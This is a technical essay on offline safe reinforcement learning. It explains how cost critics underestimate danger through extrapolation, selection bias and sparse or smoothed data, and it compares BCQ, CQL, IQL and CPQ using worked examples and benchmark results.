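In the *final buffer* experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions, so that the log would cover many different situations. The second agent then learned from the whole log. In the *concurrent* experiment, both agents trained side by side for a million steps, using the same method and growing log, but only the first agent's actions went into the log. In the *imitation* experiment, the log held a million steps by an agent that had mastered the task.

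The offline agent performed much worse than the data-collecting agent in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged from the returns it obtained. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents trained on the same data with the same algorithm. The offline agent still did worse in every trial, while the data-collecting agent's value estimates remained stable. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two initial policies was enough to cause the failure. The data-collecting agent kept testing the actions it preferred, but not those the offline agent preferred.

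In the imitation experiment, the offline agent failed to learn the task even though it was trained on an expert's data. The expert's log contained little besides competent hopping, so the critic was trained on almost no examples of what bad actions lead to. It overrated actions that the expert had not taken, and the agent soon switched to them.

DDPG can be unstable for other reasons, so these failures alone do not prove that untried actions caused them, but a further test on the expert data supports that explanation. Fujimoto and colleagues used their own method, BCQ, which keeps the agent's actions close to recorded ones, and varied how far the actions could stray. As they loosened the restriction, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) compares estimated values with actual returns on a pole-balancing task, with several offline methods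 as baselines, and concludes that inaccurate estimates can make a policy collapse or become too cautious.

### When the critic underestimates cost

The Hopper agents maximised only reward. Under a cost limit, the policy maximises estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times estimated cost, so it can also choose an action because the cost estimate is too low. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2. A recorded manoeuvre with a reward of 8 and a cost of 1 scores 6. An untried manoeuvre with the same reward but a true cost of 9 should score −10. If the cost critic estimates that cost as 0, the untried manoeuvre scores 8 and the policy chooses it, even though the reward estimate is correct.

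Raising the cost penalty $\lambda$ makes matters worse in this case. At $\lambda = 5$ the recorded manoeuvre scores only 3, while the untried one still scores 8. The untried manoeuvre's lead has grown from 2 to 5 because a higher $\lambda$ penalises actions with known costs but does not affect an action with a falsely low cost.

Selection has the same effect on cost as on reward, but in the opposite direction. If each cost estimate contains an error $\varepsilon$ that averages zero, then

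$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a\big(Q_c(s,a)+\varepsilon_a\big)\right]\le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

If ten actions all have a true cost of 10 and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate is about 7 on average. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this downward bias to explain why training a policy with a Lagrange multiplier leads to underestimated costs. They expect the bias to be more severe when the data come from other policies, because the errors are larger. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, add that underestimation makes actions with high rewards and excessive costs appear safe, and that Bellman updates pass the bias on to earlier actions.

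Many algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) does not do this for its cost critic, because the lower of two cost estimates would tend to be an underestimate, which would make the safety problem worse.

Underestimating the cost of one action also reduces the multiplier, which weakens the penalty on every action, including those whose cost the critic estimates correctly. If the estimate stays 2 below the limit, a multiplier that starts at 2 with a step size of 0.1 falls to 1.2 after four updates. The policy then accepts an overtaking manoeuvre that gains 5 units of reward for 4 units of cost, even if the data contains thousands of records of that manoeuvre and the critic estimates its cost perfectly.

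The multiplier stops falling once the policy's estimated cost rises to the limit. If the limit is 10 and the estimate is 6 too low at that point, the true cost is 16, although the estimate in the training log is exactly 10. Training may not settle at that point, because bootstrapping from untried actions adds to the instability that Lee and colleagues warn of.

### Leaving the recorded states

During training, an error in the estimated value of an untried action spreads to the value estimates of the states that lead to it. After deployment, taking that action may put the agent in a state that no driver in the data reached, where every available action is untried.

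Suppose no car in the logs exceeds 120 km/h. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 79 metres from 120 km/h. A critic that extrapolated linearly from these two distances would predict 116 metres from 150 km/h and 152 metres from 180 km/h. The true distances are 124 and 179 metres, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The critic's error is about 8 metres at 150 km/h and 26 metres at 180 km/h, so doubling the excess over 120 km/h more than triples the error. If a policy accelerates because the critic underestimates the stopping distance, the underestimate grows as the car speeds up.

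The actor's training objective averages over recorded states, so training does not directly shape what the actor does at 150 km/h, a speed absent from the data. The cost critic also updates only on recorded steps. In its targets, a single estimate for the first untried action stands for everything that happens afterwards. If that estimate leaves out a crash, no later record can reveal the omission.

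A policy that rarely leaves the data can still spend much of a trajectory outside it. If a policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the recorded states at each step and never returns, it spends an average of 37 out of 100 steps outside them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) gives a bound in which the estimate of a trajectory's total cost becomes more accurate as more of its state-action pairs fall within the data.

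An agent should sometimes take an action that is not in the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) trains a safety critic on offline data and excludes untried actions from its updates, because their bias would accumulate over successive updates. However, the paper allows untried actions in the policy that gets the agent out of danger. In some states the data contain no safe action, and an unknown action that might be safe is better than a known one that is certainly dangerous. For example, a driver heading for a collision may be right to swerve onto a verge even if no driver in the data has done so.

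### What measured costs show

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a policy's estimated cost with its true cost. Wu and colleagues did this on two example tasks for SAC-Lag, a popular actor-critic method with a Lagrange multiplier. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted cost. The critic severely underestimated this cost, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit. Gao and colleagues averaged the cost over 1,000 episodes for two other constrained methods and found consistent underestimates across several environments.

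The agents in both studies were still collecting data, so they could try the actions whose costs they underestimated, but the bias persisted. An offline agent cannot try them, so there is little reason to expect its estimates to be better. The bias in these studies also shows that noise in the estimates can be enough to make an agent underestimate costs, even for familiar actions.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measured the real costs of purely offline learners on a large set of simulated tasks. Its main results divide each policy's real cost by its limit, so any value above 1 is a violation. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to methods that keep the policy near the data. CPQ, the method of Xu and colleagues, assigns high costs to untried actions. The first column of figures is for a policy that copies all the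 recorded behaviour, safe and unsafe.

| Task or group of tasks | Copying | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym average | 2.30 | 2.88 | 2.06 | 3.15 |
| BulletGym average | 3.35 | 3.70 | 2.91 | 1.03 |
| MetaDrive (driving) average | 2.09 | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| DroneRun | 2.13 | 5.54 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| CarButton2 | 1.24 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 12.51 |

Much of the violation comes from the data. BCQ-Lag incurs almost three times the permitted cost on the SafetyGym tasks, but copying the logged behaviour also incurs more than twice the permitted cost. Cases where a learner does far worse than copying are more informative about the effect of actions outside the data. On DroneRun, BCQ-Lag incurs 5.54 times the permitted cost, against 2.13 for copying, and on CarButton2, CPQ incurs ten times as much cost as copying. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*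 (2025) reports 8.48 times the permitted cost for BCQ-Lag and 10.39 times for BEAR-Lag on a version of Hopper with a speed limit.

Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic results to inaccurate cost estimates, which can make the safety penalty negligible when they are too low and the policy too cautious when they are too high. CPQ's results fit this explanation, since it is unsafe on CarButton2 and collects almost no reward on the driving tasks. However, the main results include actual costs but not the critics' estimates, so a badly tuned multiplier could account for some of the violations. All three algorithms also have some protection against actions outside the data, so their failures may come partly from gaps in that protection and partly from poor estimates for actions in the data.

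## How does sparse data lead to unsafe behaviour?

A policy that takes only recorded actions can still break its cost limit, because a handful of records can misrepresent how dangerous an action is. The few recorded uses of a dangerous action may all have ended well by luck. If the boundary between safe and dangerous behaviour lies between two records, the critic may also smooth the change in cost between them, which gives some dangerous actions a low estimated cost.

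### Clean records by chance

Suppose a delivery van can enter a depot through any of 20 narrow gateways. Each passage has a 20% chance of scraping the van, and the log contains four passages through each gateway. The chance that all four passages through a given gateway were scrape-free is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, so about eight of the 20 gateways have no scrapes in the log. A cost critic trained on this log estimates zero scrapes per passage for these gateways. A policy that uses one of them therefore seems to be well within a limit of 0.1 scrapes per delivery, but its true rate is 0.2.

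The rate of scrapes over all 80 passages will usually be fairly close to 0.2, but the optimiser compares the gateways and picks one with the lowest estimate. The chance that at least one gateway has a clean record is over 99.99 per cent, so the estimate it picks is almost always too low by chance. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on offline learning under cost limits, describes the ideal cost critic as one whose errors average zero. The policy here violates its limit even though the gateway estimates meet this condition.

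Selection also favours actions with few records. Suppose that the depot also has a wide gate, which scrapes the van on one passage in 20, and that the log contains 1,000 passages through it. Its estimated cost will be close to the true 0.05, which is within the limit. But a gateway with no scrapes in its few records has an estimate of 0, so a policy that chooses the lower estimate switches to that gateway and quadruples its risk. The wide gate's estimate will almost certainly be above 0, because some of its 1,000 passages will have gone wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute underestimated costs to minimising over noisy estimates, and the noise is largest where records are fewest.

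Four records per gateway are still useful if the gateways differ in risk. Suppose the van scrapes ten of them 5 per cent of the time and the other ten 35 per cent. About eight of the safer group and two of the more dangerous group will then have no recorded scrapes. Choosing at random among these ten lowers the average risk from 0.2 to about 0.10. The policy has improved, but its estimated cost is 0, which doesn't show that the true cost has only just come down to the limit.

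Four passages without a scrape are weak evidence that a gateway is safe. If the van scraped 53 per cent of the time, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of four clean passages, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the scrape rate is 0.53. After $n$ clean passages, the bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which first falls below 0.05 at 59 passages.

| Recorded passages per gateway | Chance of a clean record at a true rate of 0.2 | Expected clean records among 20 gateways | 95% upper bound after a clean record |
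|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 8.2 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 59 | 0.000002 | 0.00004 | just under 0.05 |

These bounds apply to a gateway chosen before anyone looks at the log. An optimiser chooses afterwards, so the bounds must hold for all 20 gateways at once. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent risk of error equally among them, giving each 0.25 per cent. The bound after four clean passages then rises to 0.78, and a gateway needs 117 clean passages instead of 59 for its bound to fall below 0.05.

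Rare accidents are easy to miss even without selection. If an action causes a serious crash one time in 100 and the log contains 50 uses of it, the log has a 61 per cent chance of containing no crash. If it contains exactly one crash, the estimated crash rate is 0.02, twice the true rate. The estimate is right on average over many such logs, but most logs make the action look safer than it is.

The errors add up over a sequence of decisions. If a van makes ten deliveries a day, each through a gateway with no recorded scrapes, the estimated number of scrapes is zero, but the true expected number is two a day. These estimates do not diverge as the estimates for untried actions can, so training may look entirely stable.

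### Ten thousand random problems

Lee and colleagues studied the effect of scarce data on 10,000 randomly generated CMDPs. Each had 50 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. An action could lead to any of four next states, with random probabilities. Only one state gave a reward, and Lee and colleagues chose the one hardest to reach from the start. One action always had zero cost, which guaranteed that some policy could meet the cost limit. The other three had different random costs between 0 and 1 in each state. Cho and Sun later used the same kind of problem and found the largest errors in estimated cost at rarely visited state-action pairs.

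The cost limit was 0.1 per step, averaged with more weight on earlier steps. Each action in each state had a fixed immediate cost, so a single record was enough to determine it exactly. But a few records could misrepresent where the action led, and therefore which costs came later.

To create the data, Lee and colleagues weakened the best policy until it had lost a tenth of its advantage in reward over random behaviour. They also set its cost precisely. In one version of the experiment the data policy had a cost of 0.09, just within the limit, and in the other it had a cost of 0.11, just above. For each problem they collected 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 trajectories, which ended at the rewarding state or after 50 steps. They gave these data to five methods and measured the true reward and cost of the policies that came out:

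- Copying imitated the data policy.
- The planner treated the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities and computed the best policy for them.
- C-SPIBB also optimised against the recorded frequencies, but kept to the data policy's choices wherever it had fewer than five records of an action.
- The plain version of COptiDICE penalised departures from the data and applied the limit to its ordinary cost estimate.
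- The full version of COptiDICE applied the limit to a deliberately high cost estimate.

| Method | Data policy with cost 0.09 | Data policy with cost 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | approached the data policy as data grew | violated the limit |
| Planner | severe violations when data were few | violated the limit |
| C-SPIBB | fewer violations, but no reliable compliance | violated the limit |
| Plain COptiDICE | fewer violations, but no reliable compliance | violated the limit |
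| Full COptiDICE | much stricter compliance | generally met the limit |

With very little data, the planner did not even earn more reward than the data policy. Lee and colleagues explain that it exploited the most uncertain state-action pairs. Ten trajectories contain at most 500 steps, spread over 200 state-action pairs, so many pairs probably had no records. The planner's failures therefore come from both extrapolation and interpolation error. C-SPIBB comes closer to isolating interpolation error, because it departs from the data policy only where it has at least five records.

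When an action has five records, each of its four possible next states has a 3 in 8 chance of being absent from them, averaged over the random probabilities in these problems. The records therefore show only 2.5 of the four next states on average. If a missing state leads to high costs, the action's estimated cost will be too low.

Even small errors in the cost estimate can cause violations, because training tends to bring a policy's estimated cost right up to the limit. Any underestimate then means that the true cost exceeds the limit. Staying close to the data makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't provide a margin for the error that remains. Optimisation also makes underestimates more likely, because among policies with the same estimated cost, the optimiser favours those that earn high reward through behaviour whose cost the estimate has missed.

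When the data policy had a cost of 0.11, it exceeded the limit, so a learned policy could meet the limit only by moving away from it. The methods discouraged this. C-SPIBB copied the data policy's choices wherever records were scarce, including the dangerous ones. In COptiDICE, Lee and colleagues weighted the penalty for moving away from the data policy by $1/N$ for $N$ trajectories, so the penalty was strongest when data were scarcest. Some of these violations come from copying the data policy rather than from estimation error, since even a perfect copy has a cost of 0.11 no matter how much data there are.

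Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated walking robot. They built datasets in which 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the trajectories were safe. As the safe share fell, both reward and cost rose for every method. The plain version of COptiDICE severely violated its cost limit when most of the trajectories were unsafe.

### A danger line between two records

Smoothing can cause a violation even if every recorded outcome is typical. Suppose that a car's tyres grip on a certain bend up to 65 km/h, and that above this speed the car leaves the road at a cost of 100. The log contains hundreds of cars that took the bend at 64 km/h or less without trouble, and a few that took it at 74 km/h or more and left the road. If the critic draws a straight line between the two groups, its estimated cost rises from 0 at 64 km/h to 100 at 74 km/h. A policy trained to drive fast with a cost limit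 of 20 per bend then chooses 66 km/h, where the estimated cost is 20 but the true cost is 100.

This is interpolation error, because 66 km/h is only 2 km/h away from hundreds of records. Only records of cars taking the bend at speeds between 64 and 74 km/h could show the speed at which they lose grip, so a thousand more records at 64 km/h would not correct the error.

The straight line is a reasonable guess for the average over many bends, but it can be wrong on every one of them. If many bends had logs like this one, and their grip limits were spread evenly between 64 and 74 km/h, then 66 km/h would be too fast on a fifth of the bends. The average cost would be 20, as the critic estimates. But on any single bend, a car at 66 km/h either always holds the road or always leaves it. An estimate that is right only on average does not protect someone who drives the same bend every day.

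An uneven mix of records can make the estimate much worse. Suppose that another log contains 100 cars that took the bend at between 60 and 70 km/h, of which 98 stayed below 65 and two went faster and crashed. If the critic is too coarse to distinguish these speeds, it averages the two crashes with the 98 safe records and gives every speed in the range an estimated cost of 2. A policy that always takes the bend at 70 km/h then has an estimated cost of 2 and a true cost of 100, even though the log recorded both crashes correctly. Logs of careful drivers are likely to have this imbalance because they contain few records of dangerous driving.

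The actor can also choose dangerous actions even if the critic is right. For example, it can average the swerves to the left and right of the crate and drive into it. In *ISEP*, a paper on letting policies move cautiously beyond recorded actions, Chen, Zhu and Ji (2026) constructed a test with two regions of good actions and a low-reward area between them. Ninety per cent of the data came from the poorer of the two good regions and 10 per cent from the better one. A policy restricted to a single bell curve could not represent two separate choices, so it spread across the gap and often chose actions inside it. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a policy that can have several peaks.

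### The evidence that critics interpolate well

Li et al. and Yao et al. argue that deep critics estimate values well between recorded data points, and that methods that keep policies away from all unrecorded actions give up reward unnecessarily.

Li and colleagues begin with a simple task, which they call a random walk. An agent stands on a line that runs from −10 to 10 and moves up to one unit in either direction at each step. Its reward depends on its new position $s'$:

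$$r = \frac{400-(s'-10)^2}{400}.$$

The reward rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end. Li and colleagues made several datasets of 200 steps each, covering different parts of the range of states and actions, and trained a critic on each for 10,000 updates. They then compared each critic's values with the true values, found by simulating the policy. The errors tended to be low inside the convex hull of the data and near its edge, and higher further out. This pattern held across different random seeds.

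This task is easy for a smooth critic, because a full step never changes the reward by more than 0.0975 and no position is dangerous. The agent also moves by the amount it chooses, so chance can't skew the few records. In each state, Li and colleagues subtracted the smallest error of any action from the errors of all the others, so their measure is zero if the critic overrates every action by 50. That is reasonable for reward, but the measure would also be zero for a cost critic that is 50 too low for every action.

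Li and colleagues' second, harder test uses AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. They erased about a tenth of the dataset, all from two small areas on the essential routes to the goal. They compared three methods. Their own, DOGE, lets the policy choose unrecorded actions as long as they are not too far from the data. The other two are established methods: CQL, which lowers the values of unrecorded actions, and IQL, which learns only from recorded actions. The table gives scores before and after the erasure.

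| Maze | CQL | IQL | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first dataset | 65.2 → 10.7 | 70.4 → 10.2 | 80.6 → 33.2 |
| Medium, second dataset | 54.0 → 8.5 | 74.6 → 7.6 | 77.6 → 40.2 |
| Large, first dataset | 18.8 → 0 | 43.5 → 1.0 | 48.2 → 22.4 |
| Large, second dataset | 31.6 → 0 | 45.6 → 5.2 | 36.4 → 14.6 |

DOGE lost between 48 and 60 per cent of its score, while the other two lost between 84 and 100 per cent. The erased areas are wide enough to count as outside the practical support, so the result shows that a learner can generalise even beyond ordinary interpolation. However, DOGE's results varied widely between runs. On the first medium dataset, for example, the standard deviation was 27.3 around a mean of 33.2. The experiment also tested usefulness rather than safety, because the erased corridors held no hidden dangers and a robot that got lost in them only failed to reach the goal.

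Yao and colleagues provide better evidence about the level of the estimates. They trained a policy to balance a double pendulum, recorded a million steps of its behaviour, and picked the two most frequent states. In each state, they compared the critic's value with the true value at intervals of 0.01 across the whole range of actions. In both states, the best action was missing from the data. Their method's estimates were close to the true values in most cases, whereas a method that kept the policy closer to the data misjudged these actions. On 12 datasets of simulated robots, their method averaged 70.7 points and the more restrictive one averaged 58.2.

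These results make a good case for interpolating rewards. The pendulum test compares actual levels, as a cost limit would require, but it covers only two states of one task and has no separate safety cost.

### What a smooth critic can still get wrong

The theoretical support for this view is Li and colleagues' inequality, which limits how far the critic's value can change between the nearest record $x_0$ and an unrecorded point $x$. The error that matters for safety is the distance between the critic's value $\hat Q(x)$ and the true value $Q(x)$. It has three possible sources:

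$$|\hat Q(x)-Q(x)| \;\le\; |\hat Q(x)-\hat Q(x_0)| \;+\; |\hat Q(x_0)-Q(x_0)| \;+\; |Q(x_0)-Q(x)|.$$

The theorem limits only the first term on the right. The second term is the error at the record itself, including any error caused by lucky samples. The third is the change in the true value between the two points, which is large if a safety boundary lies between them. For the car at 66 km/h, whose nearest record is at 64 km/h, the three terms are 20, 0 and 100. The critic's estimate changes smoothly between the two speeds, as the theorem requires, but at 66 km/h it is still 80 too low.

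Li and colleagues also checked the inequality on three simulated robots. They generated points inside and outside the convex hull and measured how much the critic's value at each point differed from its value at the nearest record. The differences were smaller for points inside the hull than for most points outside. This confirms that the critic is smooth between records, but they did not compare the critic's values with the true ones.

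The constant $C$ can also make the inequality too loose to be useful. It depends on the size of the weights that the network needs to reproduce its training targets, and sharp differences between neighbouring records require large weights. Suppose that two inputs, each of length 1, lie 0.01 apart and have recorded costs of 0 and 100. If the network reproduces both costs, the inequality can hold only if $C$ is at least 833. With a constant that large, the inequality would allow the estimate to change by 2,500 between two inputs of length 1 that lie one unit apart.

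If the log contains no crashes, the targets are all close to zero and $C$ can be small. The inequality then keeps the critic's cost estimate close to zero near the data, even beyond a safety boundary that no record crosses. The bound is therefore tighter when a sharp rise in cost is missing from the data than when it is present, because fitting the rise requires a larger $C$.

Yao and colleagues train the critic to give an unrecorded action the same value as a recorded neighbour, and their Proposition 3 states that this value is close to the true one. The proof requires the critic to be accurate at the recorded action and the true value to change little between the two actions. For the second requirement, they cite their Proposition 2, which shows only that the *learned* critic is continuous. The proof therefore needs a separate assumption about the true value, and that assumption fails where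 the true value jumps. On the bend, the method would give 66 km/h a cost of 0, the same as 64 km/h.

Designers often define costs with such jumps. In the robot tasks of Lee and colleagues, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise. Rewards for speed or distance usually change more gradually, so a critic may interpolate reward well but cost badly from the same records.

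Randomness can smooth out a jump in cost. If the grip limit on the bend varied from day to day around 65 km/h, with a standard deviation of 0.4 km/h, the expected cost would rise continuously with speed and the true value would meet the requirement. But the expected cost would still rise from 0.6 at 64 km/h to 99.4 at 66 km/h. Near 65 km/h, copying a neighbour's cost would keep the error below 1 only if the neighbour's speed were within about 0.01 km/h of the speed being estimated.

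## What do methods that keep the policy close to the data fix?

Most offline methods keep the policy, the critic or both close to recorded actions. This works well against extrapolation error, because a wrong estimate for driving straight at the crate does no harm if the policy never does it. It does much less about interpolation error, because a swerve with five lucky records still counts as a recorded action. It can also reduce safety when the recorded drivers were themselves dangerous.

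Most later work builds on BCQ, CQL and IQL, three algorithms published between 2019 and 2021. They maximise reward and have no separate cost limit, so a designer has to account for safety by subtracting cost from the reward. To compare them, suppose swerving right around the crate earns a reward of 10, swerving left earns 5, and each unit of cost cancels one unit of reward. Swerving right has an expected cost of 10, so its true value is 0, and swerving left is the better choice because it is worth 5. But none of the five recorded swerves to the right ended in a skid, so a critic that fits the records estimates the value of swerving right at 10.

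### Choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ, short for batch-constrained deep Q-learning. It first trains a generative model $G_\omega$ on the recorded actions, so that the model produces random actions resembling those the drivers took in a given state. The policy draws $n$ of these candidates, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest score:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i+\xi_i}\ \hat Q(s,\,a_i+\xi_i),\qquad a_i\sim G_\omega(s),\quad |\xi_i|\le\Phi,\quad i=1,\dots,n.$$

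A separate network chooses the adjustment $\xi_i$ to raise the score. BCQ imitates the data when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when there are very many candidates and the adjustment is unlimited.

If the environment is deterministic and small enough for a table, and the data comes from complete trajectories, the same restriction leads to the best policy that uses only recorded actions. This policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every recorded state. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that exact evaluation in a random environment may require infinitely many records. They repeated their three experiments with BCQ and added a fourth, in which an expert produced 100,000 steps, taking random actions 30 per cent of the time and adding heavy noise to the rest. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every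 experiment, and its value estimates remained stable.

At the crate, BCQ rarely generates 0 or 25 degrees as a candidate, provided that the generative model keeps the two clusters of swerves apart. It generates swerves to the right about as often as they appear in the data. The chance of at least one swerve to the right is 5 per cent with 10 candidates and 39 per cent with 100. Whenever there is one, the policy takes it, because its estimated value is 10 and that of a swerve to the left is 5. BCQ trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate, but two critics fitted to the same five outcomes may well give similar estimates.

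### Lowering the value of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy free and changes the critic. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\min_{Q}\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

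Here $y$ is the Bellman target and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the values of actions that the learned policy prefers and raises the values of recorded ones. According to Levine and colleagues, the Bellman term keeps the values of recorded actions close to their targets, so the penalty mostly lowers the inflated values of untried actions. For a suitable $\alpha$, the critic's estimate of the policy's value is at most its true value. This bound holds for the policy as a whole, but the critic may still overestimate a single action that the drivers often took.

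In a table, each update lowers the value of an action by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Swerving right makes up only 0.5 per cent of the data, so the reduction for a policy that always swerves right is $199\alpha$. For a policy that always swerves left, it is about $0.005\alpha$. CQL therefore discourages the rare swerve, but its penalty depends on the action's share of the records, while interpolation error depends on how many records of the action there are. In a log of 100,000 drivers, 500 swerves to the right would be enough for a good estimate, yet the penalty at the same $\alpha$ would still be $199\alpha$. In a state that only five drivers reached, all of them steering right, the penalty for a policy that always steers right would be zero, despite there being so few records.

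The dependence on shares also makes CQL needlessly conservative in some cases. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. The formula explains why. If the expert's action makes up half of the records in a state, always choosing it incurs a penalty of $\alpha$. If it makes up a tenth, the penalty is $9\alpha$, although the action is just as good.

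### Learning only from recorded actions

BCQ and CQL still ask the critic about actions that the policy proposes. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, never does so in training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduces a second function, $V(s)$, which summarises the values of the recorded actions in a state:

$$\min_V\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf 1(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big],\qquad u=\hat Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

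The setting $\tau$ lies between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best one. The critic then learns from the target $r+\gamma V(s')$, which contains no action proposed by the policy. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp\big(\beta(\hat Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)$. As *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains, $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from copying the data toward always taking the action with the highest estimated value.

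Only recorded actions with lucky outcomes can therefore inflate a target, and $\tau$ controls by how much. The results at the crate, where the best true value is 5, are as follows.

| Setting $\tau$ | $V(s)$ with 995 records valued at 5 and five at 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.06 |
| 0.9 | 5.22 |
| 0.99 | 6.66 |
| 0.999 | 9.17 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a setting of 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and limiting the effect of noise in a finite sample. In tests for *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high setting reduced IQL's total return by 16.2 per cent.

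A low $\tau$ protects the value of the state better than it protects the policy. With $\beta=1$, each swerve to the right has $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of a swerve to the left. The five swerves to the right therefore carry 43 per cent of the total weight, which is how often the policy swerves right. IQL's separation of $\hat Q$ and $V$ is meant to keep a lucky outcome from passing for a good action, because $\hat Q$ averages over an action's outcomes before $V$ compares actions. But that average is already wrong here, because the five recorded outcomes don't include a skid.

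### When the recorded drivers were unsafe

Xu and colleagues argue that keeping the policy close to the data can conflict with meeting a cost limit. The obvious way to add a limit is to attempt both, training a cost critic as well as constraining the policy. Suppose that 30 per cent of the drivers follow other cars too closely, at a cost of 40 per journey, and the rest incur no cost. The average cost is then 12. To meet a limit of 10, a policy must follow too closely on at most 25 per cent of journeys. If it also has to match the drivers' habits to within three percentage points, it must follow too closely on at least 27 per cent, and its average cost will be at least 10.8, however accurate the critic is.

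In their tests, BEAR-Lag ran into this problem. Its two multipliers, one for the cost limit and one for closeness to the data, rose in turn until reward had little influence on the policy. Removing the unsafe drivers' records would end the conflict, but Xu and colleagues object that it would also remove the most rewarding stretches of driving, which a good policy could combine with safe ones.

Their own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the demand for closeness and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It has three steps.

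1. The cost critic learns from the data as usual, with an extra term that raises the cost of OOD actions:

$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q_c-y_c)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

Here $y_c$ is the Bellman target for cost, and $\nu$ stands for the policy's actions that look unfamiliar. To find them, CPQ trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses recorded actions into short codes. CPQ flags any action whose code is far from the usual range. The weight $\alpha$ grows until the estimated cost of the flagged actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

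2. The reward critic learns from the target

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf 1\big(Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\big)\,Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

so it counts the future as worth 0 whenever the next action is too costly or too unfamiliar.

3. The policy maximises $\mathbf 1(Q_c\le\kappa)\,Q_r$, which gives unsafe actions a score of 0.

A score of 0 deters the policy only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If every safe action had a negative value, an unsafe action with a score of 0 would look better. They explain that they didn't simply reverse the signs in CQL because this would raise the estimated cost of every action the policy takes, including those in the data. Nor could they use a Lagrange multiplier, because the raised cost estimates spread to recorded actions near the edge of the data and distort the trade-off between reward and cost.

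CPQ protects against the rare swerve to the right only if the autoencoder flags it. The swerve's estimated cost then rises above the limit, and the policy avoids it. Otherwise, the critic's cost estimate stays at 0. The proof that CPQ meets the limit doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the estimated cost and assumes exact Bellman updates, which leaves out the error from having few records.

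Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots with a limit on the force applied at the joints. Half of the two million records came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. At times its cost was well below the limit because the autoencoder had mistakenly flagged recorded actions. These experiments test extrapolation error fairly but barely test interpolation error, because the immediate cost was the force itself. A single record was enough to determine that cost, and there were no rare accidents to miss.

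### What caution costs in reward

CPQ did worse in later comparisons. Keswani and colleagues ran it on 26 tasks from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, with limits of 10 units of cost per episode in SafetyGym and 5 in the other two groups of tasks. Each cell in the table below gives reward, then cost. Both are scaled, so a reward of 0 matches the worst trajectory in the data, a reward of 1 matches the best, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit. FOCAL is their own method.

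| Average over tasks | Copying | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| BulletGym | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.32 / 5.28 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
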